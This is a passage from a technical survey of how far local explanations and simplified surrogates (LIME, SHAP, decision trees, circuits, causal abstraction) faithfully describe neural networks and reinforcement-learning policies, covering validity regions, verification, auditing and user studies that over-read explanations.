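In a cube with a half-width of 0.03, the model outputs 3 at the corner where every input is 0.03, while the rule gives 2.25, an error of three times the tolerance. But at a random point, positive and negative inputs mostly cancel, so fewer than one in 100 million points has a sum beyond ±1. Uniform sampling should therefore accept this cube almost every time. Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless report a half-width of about 0.01 from 10,000 uniform samples, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe.

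The samples support a claim about the region's purity, meaning the share of its points where the rule holds, but they don't show that the rule holds at every point. A region with one bad point in 100 million is still good enough for many uses.

On real data, the cubes for LIME were typically much wider than those for SHAP. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that SHAP fits the explained input closely, while LIME fits it less well but applies to inputs farther away. In one credit example, LIME's rule was outside tolerance even at the explained input, so the algorithm returned no region for LIME, although it found one for SHAP. Some of SHAP's cubes may also be narrow because Shapley values were applied to other inputs as if they were slopes, which they are not.

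Dhurandhar and colleagues also checked whether inputs in the same region have similar explanations. They computed new LIME lists for other credit records and compared the order of the features in each list with the order in the original. The average rank correlation was 0.74 for records inside the region and 0.61 for records outside it, a moderate difference.

### Searching discrete states exactly

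If a policy has discrete states, an algorithm can query every state in the region. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state by a few variables. For a taxi that has to fetch a passenger, the variables are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Two states are neighbours if they differ in only one variable, by one step if it is a number or by any change if it is a category.

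The algorithm starts at the explained state and queries the policy at each neighbour. If the policy takes the same action there, the algorithm adds that state to the region and goes on to its neighbours; otherwise, the state marks the edge. The algorithm finds the complete connected set of states in which the policy takes the same action, along with the nearest states in which it doesn't.

This method uses no surrogate, so its regions describe the policy itself. If the region for "drive south" contains 125 states, the policy drives south in all of them. The search also returns only states connected to the explained one. The two intervals for |p| show why this is useful. An explanation for p = 2 should not also cover p = −0.3, because the rule fails for some values between them.

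The size of a region should be interpreted together with the action. When the trained taxi policy picked up a passenger, the region had only three states, which differed in the destination. This is sensible because the taxi can only pick up a passenger at the right place. When the policy drove south, the region had 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drove north from the same starting state, and its region contained only that state. But when an untrained policy drove into a wall, its region had nine states, more than the region for the correct pickup.

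The region depends on the variables the user chooses and can include states that the taxi could never reach from the state being explained. A long list of states may need a further summary before a person can use it. Search time grows with the size of the region, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version of the search that stops after finding the nearest states with a different action.

### Proving an error bound from the weights

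Someone with access to a neural network's weights can try to prove that |f − g| stays below ε throughout a box. They attach the rule to the network so that the combined model outputs f(x) − g(x). A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, then searches the box for an input where this output is above ε or below −ε. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives the general form of such a query as a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. If the verifier proves that no input in the box gives an unsafe output, the purity is 100 percent for any distribution inside the box.

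For f = |p| and p between 0.9 and 2.7, the network uses a single affine piece, so the difference is 0.3125p − 0.5625. An affine function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at corners. Here the largest is about 0.28, at p = 2.7, and the smallest is about −0.28, at p = 0.9. The rule is therefore within a tolerance of 0.3 at every point in this range.

A box in a larger network can contain many pieces, and checking each one may take too long. Faster methods bound many pieces at once, but the bounds can be too loose. In the example, f lies between 0.9 and 2.7, and g lies between 1.18 and 2.42. If we ignore that both depend on the same p, we can only conclude that f − g lies between −1.52 and 1.52. Better methods use linear bounds to track this dependence, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are still too loose.

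*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that verifiers can now routinely certify that moderately large image networks are robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the predicted class. Transformers and other highly complex architectures remain difficult to verify. Adding a linear rule to the query should make little difference to which networks can be verified, because most of the difficulty comes from the network.

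Some pairs of models are much easier to compare. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest difference between two models over a chosen set of inputs. If both are decision trees, the difference is constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other, so checking every overlapping pair gives the exact maximum. For combinations of many trees, the paper gives only bounds, and it leaves methods tailored to neural networks to later work.

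Running the proof on a surrogate that is easier to verify doesn't solve the problem. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that past work had not shown that formal explanations of a surrogate are accurate enough for the complex model. Even a proof about the original network covers only the property in the query. For the function |p|, a verifier would confirm the error bound for p between −0.5 and −0.2, even though the rule's slope has the wrong sign there.

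### When visited states fill little of the box

Havasi and colleagues measure purity by volume, so every part of the box counts equally, even though a policy may visit only a tiny part of it. For example, suppose a policy receives two speed readings, p and q, each between 0 and 1. If they differ by less than 0.0005, it outputs p. Otherwise it treats the sensors as faulty and outputs a fixed value of 0.5. In normal operation the readings always agree.

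At p = q = 0.5 the policy outputs 0.5, and a surrogate might give the rule "always output 0.5". With a tolerance of 0.1, this rule holds wherever the readings disagree, which is 99.9 percent of the square. Where they agree, it holds only for speeds between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule's purity is about 99.92 percent by volume, but 20 percent on visited states if the visited speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

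This rule would pass a test with 459 uniform samples about 69 percent of the time. Passing would be the correct result, because the rule's purity by volume is above 99 percent. But the result is about faulty sensors, and a reader would probably take it as evidence about normal driving.

The mismatch grows with the number of features. Even if HalfCheetah's visited states spanned half of the box in each of the 17 dimensions, they would fill at most 1/131,072 of its volume, and 459 uniform samples would probably include none of them.

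Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, discuss a measure that avoids much of this problem. The usual measure takes an explanation fitted at a real data point and tests it on artificial points nearby. Their mirrored version fits explanations at the artificial points and tests them at the real one:

E[(gₓ′(x) − f(x))²],

where x is a real data point, x′ is a random point near it and gₓ′ is the rule fitted at x′. This makes the score less sensitive to odd behaviour away from the data. It evaluates a whole system of explanations, though, and not the region of a single rule.

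If two sensors always agree in the visited states, a rule that uses the wrong one still has a purity of 100 percent when tested only on those states. Predicting how the policy responds to changes therefore also requires testing the rule on deliberately changed states.

### What an outside auditor can check

Someone who doesn't trust the provider of an explanation may have only a record of decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision, the local rule and the rule's region for each. The auditor can't choose new inputs or look inside the model, so they can check a rule only if other inputs in the sample fall inside its region.

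The smaller the region, the more recorded decisions an auditor needs to test it. If a region contains one in 10,000 inputs, collecting the 459 samples for the purity test above would take about 4.6 million decisions. An auditor with query access could instead generate 459 suitable inputs inside the region and test them directly, however small it was.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can't, in general, avoid needing this many decisions by combining weak evidence from many regions. They construct models for which an auditor can't tell from a few points in each region whether the rules are accurate. For some models and explanations, the number of decisions needed therefore grows almost in inverse proportion to the share of inputs in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method that works if all regions are reasonably large.

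In high dimensions, accurate linear rules can require extremely small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data on three concentric spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball either misclassifies at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. That fraction is one in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 69 trillion with 30. The example is artificial, but its model and distribution are simple.

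They conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot reliably audit such systems, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because a rule can match the model's decisions and still mislead in other ways.

### A procedure for checking a region

The following steps apply to a local rule for a policy. Step 6 is unnecessary for a classifier, because a classifier doesn't affect its own later inputs.

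1. Choose the tolerance before seeing any results. It should be smaller than any error that would matter in use. To support claims about direction, it should also be no more than half of the smallest change that the rule will be used to predict. For a policy with a few possible actions, require the same action.
2. Choose the distribution. Use visited states to predict normal behaviour, and add deliberately changed states to predict responses to changes. Keep some episodes for the later steps. Consecutive states are often nearly identical, so 459 states from one episode are not 459 independent samples. Drawing one state per episode avoids this.
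3. Search outwards from the explained state, and keep only the part of the region that is connected to it. An exact search is best if the states are discrete and few enough. For continuous states, a box allows each feature its own range. If the weights are available and the network is small enough, try to prove the error bound.
4. Fix the region, then test it on fresh samples from the chosen distribution. For a purity of 99 percent with a 1 percent risk of a false pass, all 459 samples must be within tolerance. Anyone who wants to allow one failure has to decide this beforehand and use 662 samples. If the test fails and the region changes, the next test needs new samples and a smaller δ.
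5. Check the slope. Move one feature across the region while keeping the others fixed, and compare the change in the policy's output with the change the rule predicts. Do this even for features that normally move together, although it leads to states the policy doesn't visit. Repeat it with smaller steps, because the output may rise and fall within the region.
6. Run a closed-loop check. Let the rule choose the actions while the state is inside the region, and return control to the policy when it leaves. Compare the resulting states and rewards with those of the policy from the same starting points, because errors within tolerance can still add up over many steps.
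7. Measure coverage on episodes that played no part in the search, and publish it with the limits of the region.

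## Testing whether the rule and the model work in the same way

A validity region shows where a rule's outputs match the model's, but the two may still reach those outputs in different ways. Three kinds of test bear on this, listed here by how much access they need:

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass supports | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Queries on inputs of an unfamiliar kind | The rule predicts the model's outputs for that kind of input | The rule doesn't extend there, though it may still hold on familiar inputs |
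| Changed inputs | Queries on inputs that differ in one chosen respect | The rule gives the right effect for that change | The rule gives that feature the wrong role |
| Changed components | Access to the model's internals | Part of the model acts like a step in the rule | The model lacks that step, or has it in a different part |

### New inputs of a known kind

In an ordinary held-out test, the new inputs resemble those used to fit the surrogate. A harder test uses inputs that differ from those in a known way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran a controlled version of this test on small language models that completed strings of brackets such as "([]){}". The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep in training. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening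 bracket.

The second attention layer performs most of this computation, so only that layer was simplified. In attention, each token has a query and a key vector, and it takes the most information from the tokens whose keys best match its query. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these vectors vary most. Another sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.

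The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate, so anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

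A third simplification, which gave all of the attention to the single best-matching token, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on unseen patterns too, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

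Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced vectors kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even may be enough to pick the right bracket in a simple string, but not in a string with several candidates at odd depths. The method's directions came from 1,000 training strings, so it could easily drop a feature that varies little in those strings and matters only in unfamiliar ones. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings might help, but some important features may vary little in those strings too.

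Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75 percent for Java and 61 percent for an unseen language. These models are still small, and they were simplified only one component at a time.

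Later work on circuits also has mixed results. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that a well-known circuit for working out who receives an object in a sentence can fail systematically on some harmless inputs. In the 2026 paper's own experiments on a copying task, circuits found with rare words reached 92.1 percent accuracy on common words in the largest model. Circuits found with common words reached only 71.7 percent on rare ones, probably because they were smaller and lacked some of the connections needed for rare words.

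### The Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

Testing on new inputs can't show which of two features a model uses if the features still move together, as the speed readings p and q did. The video game Pong provides a natural example. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and distances, then used VIPER to distil the policies into decision trees. In one Pong state, the tree's decision path compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

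The researchers then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and this paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable signal.

Because the correlation is so high, the tree could have used the paddle even if the policy used the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The altered game was not too hard, since an agent trained without any information about the opponent could play both versions.

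Agents that learned from the screen image failed in the same way. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that affect an agent's output, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had taken such a map to show that another strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. That conclusion was close to what Delfosse and colleagues found, but the map did not reveal that an agent can use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball.

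Hiding the opponent may have disrupted the image-based agents because they had never seen a screen without it. A version of the game called Lazy Enemy keeps everything visible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that whenever the ball moves towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's position in the game's memory so that its paddle stays still. They report that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers agents' scores. According to *HackAtari* (2024), agents can learn to play Lazy Enemy if they train on it.

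Scores are an indirect measure because many faults can lower them. Suppose the ball is heading for height 60 while the opponent's paddle stands still at height 100. An agent that follows the ball moves towards 60, and one that follows the opponent's paddle moves towards 100. Comparing the agent's move with the surrogate's would test the rule directly.

Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to 17 Atari games. They mostly chose changes that make a game no harder for people, because a lower score in a harder game may only reflect the difficulty. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels. Every type of agent scored lower overall on the altered games. The smallest drop, about 20 percent, was in a type of agent that acts on a list of objects. IMPALA, an image-based type,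 still scored above human level on average. The researchers also tested 128 people and report that these players adapted far better than the agents.

They conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A drop in performance shows that a policy depends on something that changed, but it doesn't identify the shortcut, and a network that uses the right objects could still misread an unfamiliar picture. The Pong result is stronger because the test changed the one feature that the tree had already pointed to.

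### Agreement between language models

Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement on outputs separately from agreement on responses, so their results show how well one predicts the other. Because their surrogate is another large language model rather than a simplified one, the results don't show how well a linear formula or a tree would do as a surrogate.

They compared eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which they call the sentence's attribution. They measured agreement between two models as the squared correlation of their attributions, so agreement isn't reduced if one model's attributions are consistently twice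 as large as the other's.

The medians given earlier, 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, cover all pairs of models. The medians between open models and the closed models they might stand in for were 0.669 and 0.404. Repeating the measurements gave an upper limit of at least 0.913 for attributions, and shuffling them gave 0.175. The attributions therefore had something in common, but far less than measurement noise would have allowed.

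Part of the gap between predictions and attributions arises because both models' predictions are correlated with the correct answer. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +2 when the answer is yes and −2 when it is no, and the answer is yes for half of the questions. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a variance of 1, independently of the other's. The covariance between the models' log-odds is then 4 and each variance is 5, so the squared correlation is (4/5)², or 0.64. The models seem to agree well, although their log-odds are unrelated among questions with the same answer. This doesn't raise the agreement between attributions, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the average cancels.

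When Chlenski and colleagues controlled for the correct answer, the gap narrowed or reversed:

| Questions compared | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions. If both models are right, their log-odds have the same sign, which removes much of the variation that could produce a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat these rows as a diagnostic. The table weakens the claim that models agree on answers while disagreeing about the reasons. But an attribution agreement of 0.43 leaves more than half of the variation in one model's responses unexplained by the other's. Agreement fell to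 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences.

A surrogate can be much better for some inputs than for others. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, was the best surrogate for the closed model GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time. Choosing by word overlap would have been right 63 percent of the time, and guessing 29 percent. In the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help find those where it was a good surrogate.

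The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median agreement of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in another model's attributions. Similar internal measurements are therefore weak evidence that two models respond alike, let alone that they compute their answers in the same way.

### Swapping intermediate values

Researchers need to change a model's steps to test a claim about them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of such tests. It treats both the network and a proposed simple algorithm as causal models, in which some variables determine others. An alignment says which units of the network correspond to each variable of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network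 always lead to corresponding results.

The usual change is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but sets some units to the values they have for another input, the source. This has an advantage over setting units to zero, because each group of swapped units takes values the network really produces, though perhaps never in that combination.

The hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which showed how a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step, makes a good example. In its first layer, e + f is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal, and g + h does the same for c and d. The output is ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). Consider two accounts of how it works:

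- Account 1: check whether a and b differ, check whether c and d differ, and output true if both checks succeed.
- Account 2: check whether a and b differ, check whether the number of differing pairs is even, and output true if both checks succeed.

If a and b differ and the number of differing pairs is even, both pairs must differ, so the two accounts give the same output for all 16 inputs. But the second check is different in each account. Suppose that in both accounts, g and h carry the result of this check.

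Suppose a and b differ in the base input but c and d are equal, while neither pair differs in the source input. In the source, the second check fails in account 1 because c and d are equal, but succeeds in account 2 because zero is even. If we copy g and h from the source into the base, account 1 predicts false and account 2 predicts true. The network computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, which is false, as account 1 predicts.

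There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. Account 1 correctly predicts the network's output after the swap for all of them, and account 2 for 192, or 75 percent. Geiger and colleagues call the share of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just ordinary accuracy on outputs, which is 100 percent for both accounts.

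A failed test counts against the algorithm and the alignment together. Account 2 might still describe a network that stores its second check in other units, so a researcher has to try other alignments before rejecting the algorithm. Finding the right alignment is harder in a trained network, which may spread one variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe a method that searches for a rotation of a layer's values that makes each variable correspond to a few of the rotated coordinates. A search with more freedom is more likely to find a match by chance, so the final test should use pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

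Most local rules don't come with an alignment. The braking formula from the start, 0.8 × closing speed − 0.1 × distance, has two intermediate values, the two products. To claim that a network works this way, someone has to say which units hold each product. Suppose the base state has a closing speed of 10 and a distance of 20, so the formula gives 8 − 2 = 6. If the source has a closing speed of 5, copying its values into the units for the speed term should reduce the braking force to 4 − 2 = 2. If no group of units behaves like this, the formula may still predict the force well, but it doesn't describe the network's steps.

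Geiger and colleagues make the same point about LIME. Its fidelity measure compares only the input-output behavior of the surrogate and the original model, even if the surrogate has a rich internal structure, such as a decision tree. LIME gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically but have different internals, and its developers present this as an advantage. LIME's fidelity is therefore no evidence about the steps between input and output.

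Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that passing an interchange test is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a model implements the proposed algorithm. They devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each algorithm. All were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy is little help in identifying which algorithm a model uses.

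They then compared the models' hidden representations. If two models use the same algorithm, a variant of the first model should be about as similar to the second model as it is to the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting model and a counting model scored 0.01. This method could compare a policy with a neural network distilled from it without anyone having to write down what either computes. It couldn't be used for a linear formula, which has no hidden representations.

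### Whether there is one mechanism to find

Unlike interchange tests, which start from a proposed algorithm, circuit discovery starts from the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a method that goes through a network's connections one by one, replacing the signal on each with the signal from a corrupted prompt and removing the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form the circuit.

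In their main task, copying, the model should continue the text "A B C D … A B C" with D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They then ran the method three times for each group in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, on average, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. Yet in all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy on the band it came from. Removing any circuit's connections from the model reduced accuracy to almost zero.

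Two different circuits can both pass the test of necessity. Suppose three units carry copies of one signal, and the output switches on if at least two copies arrive. Any two units are sufficient to switch it on. Removing those two leaves one copy, which is too few, so every pair also passes the test of necessity. There are three such circuits, and any two of them share only one unit.

The network in this example has a single mechanism, which uses all three units, so no one pair can be singled out as the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the real models. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits gave 81 to 97 percent as much benefit on the other bands as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the method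 draws from a set of interchangeable subgraphs, and that differences between circuits are not evidence of different mechanisms.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Six of these models used different groups of components for the two tasks, and the tests detected this. The tests could still have missed differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy on the copying task. The tests also did not cover differences between positions in the text or between features inside one component.

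A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly the test excludes the rest of the network. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the method rejected, so they test a much larger part of the network than the circuit diagram shows. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

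Interchangeable connections are a mild form of non-uniqueness because the circuits may all carry out the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe a more troubling result by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every possible explanation of some very small networks trained on logical functions. Several different algorithms passed the usual interchange tests for the same network, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. If this also holds for large networks, passing the tests shows only that a surrogate is one account that fits the interventions tried so far. Distinguishing it from a rival account requires an intervention for which the two predict different results, as with the second check in the XOR network. If no such intervention exists, the two accounts may simply be different descriptions of one computation.

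### Whether faithfulness matters if the predictions are right

In the discussion of the XOR experiment, the researchers argued that faithfulness is a stronger claim than correct prediction. They were replying to a commenter who doubted that tests of internal steps were worth the effort and held that faithfulness is about how well an account predicts a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two systems can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. An explanation that attributes the school method to the first system would predict every output correctly but still be false.

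The commenter declined to argue about definitions, but answered that an unfaithful account matters only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. On this view, if an account predicts the model's output for every input anyone might use, it doesn't matter in practice whether the model takes the steps the account describes. Testing outputs also avoids having to decide which steps in the account should correspond to which steps in the model, which the work on circuits shows to be difficult.

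The researchers care about the steps because some questions are about the method, such as whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it, or whether its written reasoning reflects what it computed.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation has to predict. Clearing the first layer's results in the XOR network changes the network's output but not the transcoder's, so the transcoder wrongly predicts the edit's effect even though it matches every output of the unedited network. People who only run the model can ignore such errors, as long as their tests cover the inputs that will occur.

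That condition is hard to meet, because nobody can test every input a policy might receive. Knowing the steps can help to decide which untested inputs are risky. For example, a network that multiplies by repeated addition and has room for only 100 additions will fail to multiply by 1,000. Someone who knows the method can predict this failure, but someone who knows only that the network is right for small numbers can't.

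But an account of the steps can also mislead if nobody tests it on new inputs. In the bracket models, giving all the attention to one token was a reasonable simplification of what the layer did, and the simplified model predicted the original's outputs well even on unfamiliar patterns. It still overestimated how well the original would handle deeper nesting, which Friedman and colleagues discovered only by running both models on deeper strings.

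## How readers over-read a rule and how to report one

Readers over-read a rule when they take it to show more about the original model than the checks made on it support. For example, someone who learns that a tree agrees with a policy in 95 percent of states may conclude that the policy makes the same comparisons as the tree, which would take a harder test to establish. User studies could show how common over-reading is, but two recent studies of distilled policies mainly measured whether people can follow the rule.

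### Following the tree and predicting the policy

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) distilled policies for two Atari games into decision trees and tested one tree, which imitates a PPO policy for MsPacman, on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw game states and the tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, even if the policy would have chosen a different action.

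One path through the tree outputs action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. Given the values 6,893, 765 and 6,188, anyone can answer "action 7" without knowing what the features stand for or having seen the game. A perfect score on this task would show that people can read the tree, but not that the policy also takes action 7 in that state. The tree is weak evidence of what the policy does there, because Qian and Zhao fitted it to only 36 states, one for each pair of the game's nine actions.

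Scoring readers' answers against the tree rather than the policy can change the result considerably. Suppose readers trace a tree correctly 95 percent of the time, and the tree agrees with the policy in 78 percent of states, as one of the LunarLander trees did. If the two errors are independent, readers who use the tree to predict the policy will be right about 74 percent of the time, plus the few cases where the errors cancel out. A study that scores the same answers against the tree would report 95 percent.

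Trust ratings have a similar problem. In their methods section, Qian and Zhao describe a task in which participants watch clips of the original policy and the surrogate and rate both, but when they report the experiment they mention only ratings of the tree. High trust in a tree is a good result only if that trust is warranted. In RoadRunner, the other game, their tree for a DQN policy earned more reward than the policy but agreed with it in only 54.7 percent of states. A reader who trusted that tree as an account of the policy would be wrong about almost half of the policy's decisions.

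The later study by Qian and colleagues, with 50 participants, has the same design and may overlap with the first. Its four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the MsPacman tree in the same paper tests feature 13 first, so readers couldn't follow even its first branch. The values do fit the tree from the earlier paper. Qian and colleagues probably reused the old questions, and perhaps some of the old answers, though they don't say so. Until they clarify this, the two studies should not count as independent evidence about two methods.

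It is also useful to measure confidence, because readers who over-read a rule often make wrong predictions with confidence. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compares tree and text explanations. Participants answered four prediction questions in each of two phases and rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. Each phase's total is the summed confidence of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, and the main score is the second phase's total minus the first's.

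This score can rise without any gain in accuracy. If someone gets three out of four answers right in both phases but their confidence rises from 0.4 to 1, their score rises from 0.8 to 2. With one out of four right, the same change in confidence lowers the score from −0.8 to −2. The researchers also used scores without confidence weights, which avoids the problem. To detect over-reading directly, a study could add questions that readers can't answer from the rule, such as ones about states outside its validity region, and offer "can't tell" as an option.

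### Reward bars that were right and still hard to use

Anderson and colleagues scored people's understanding of the agent itself. They recruited 124 people with no background in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw bars showing the expected reward of each type for each action, a second saw importance maps of the agent's input, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions.

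Only the group that saw both reward bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. The researchers also pooled everyone who saw reward bars, with or without maps, and this group did significantly better than the rest. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the bars, because it includes the people who saw both.

Predictions did not improve in any group. Participants predicted each attack before they saw its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions. On several decisions where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, all four groups did worse than random guessing. On one of these, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. On three other decisions, the control group did best and the people with both explanations did worst, apparently because they had too much information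 to process. That last group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

This agent chooses the action whose components have the highest sum, and the bars show those components, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the cause. But a bar chart for one state doesn't show the region in which the same comparison holds. To predict the next attack, participants needed to know how the bars would change with the objects' health and positions, which the chart didn't show.

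The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates. The component for damage to friendly units was strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, because the estimates still allowed for the random moves of training, some of which hit friendly units. Juozapaitis and colleagues warned about this mismatch. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen reward bars. One wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid" of what might happen, which adds the reader's interpretation to the agent's negative estimate.

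### How data scientists use SHAP

Technical training doesn't prevent over-reading. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including SHAP software. Many did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used the tools to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. The paper also cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

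Another of its examples shows how a warning sign can be dismissed. When stakeholders found some feature importances counterintuitive, a data scientist reminded them that machine-learning models don't approach data as humans do. That may be true, but it would excuse any result, including one caused by a data error or a spurious correlation. A better response would be to change the feature and query the model again.

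*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes an easy check using a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on a dataset if a GAM easily matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. Otherwise, the practitioner should be wary of them. The check gives the right warning for f = x₁·x₂ with inputs of ±1, where no sum of separate curves does better than a constant.

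Readers can still misread a SHAP score from a model that passes the test. Models A and B have only one feature each, so both are GAMs and pass. They received the same score earlier, but one rises and the other falls near the explained input. Their curves show the direction of the effect, while their scores do not. So when a GAM fits well, its curves are more useful to a reader than a list of scores.

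### Explanations read as facts about the data

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose a shop's sales rise by 2 for each unit of advertising and don't respond to discounts, but the shop has always raised both together by the same amount. A regression with a small penalty on squared weights learns

sales = advertising + discounts,

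plus a constant. A report that gives each feature a weight of 1 is exactly right about this model. A manager who concludes that discounts increase sales will lose money, because raising discounts alone does nothing. The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise has the additional problem that its Shapley values may not even describe the model's response.

Readers can also over-read a model that is readable from the start. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares GAMs trained with different algorithms and warns that a GAM can predict accurately but misrepresent the patterns in the data. Models that used fewer features also often had larger errors for minority classes. A model may therefore look simple partly because it leaves out something that matters to a small group.

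To support a claim about the world, a researcher needs real-world evidence, such as a trial in which some shops raise only their discounts. The researcher can use the model's explanation to help choose which trial to run.

### Whether a false model can explain

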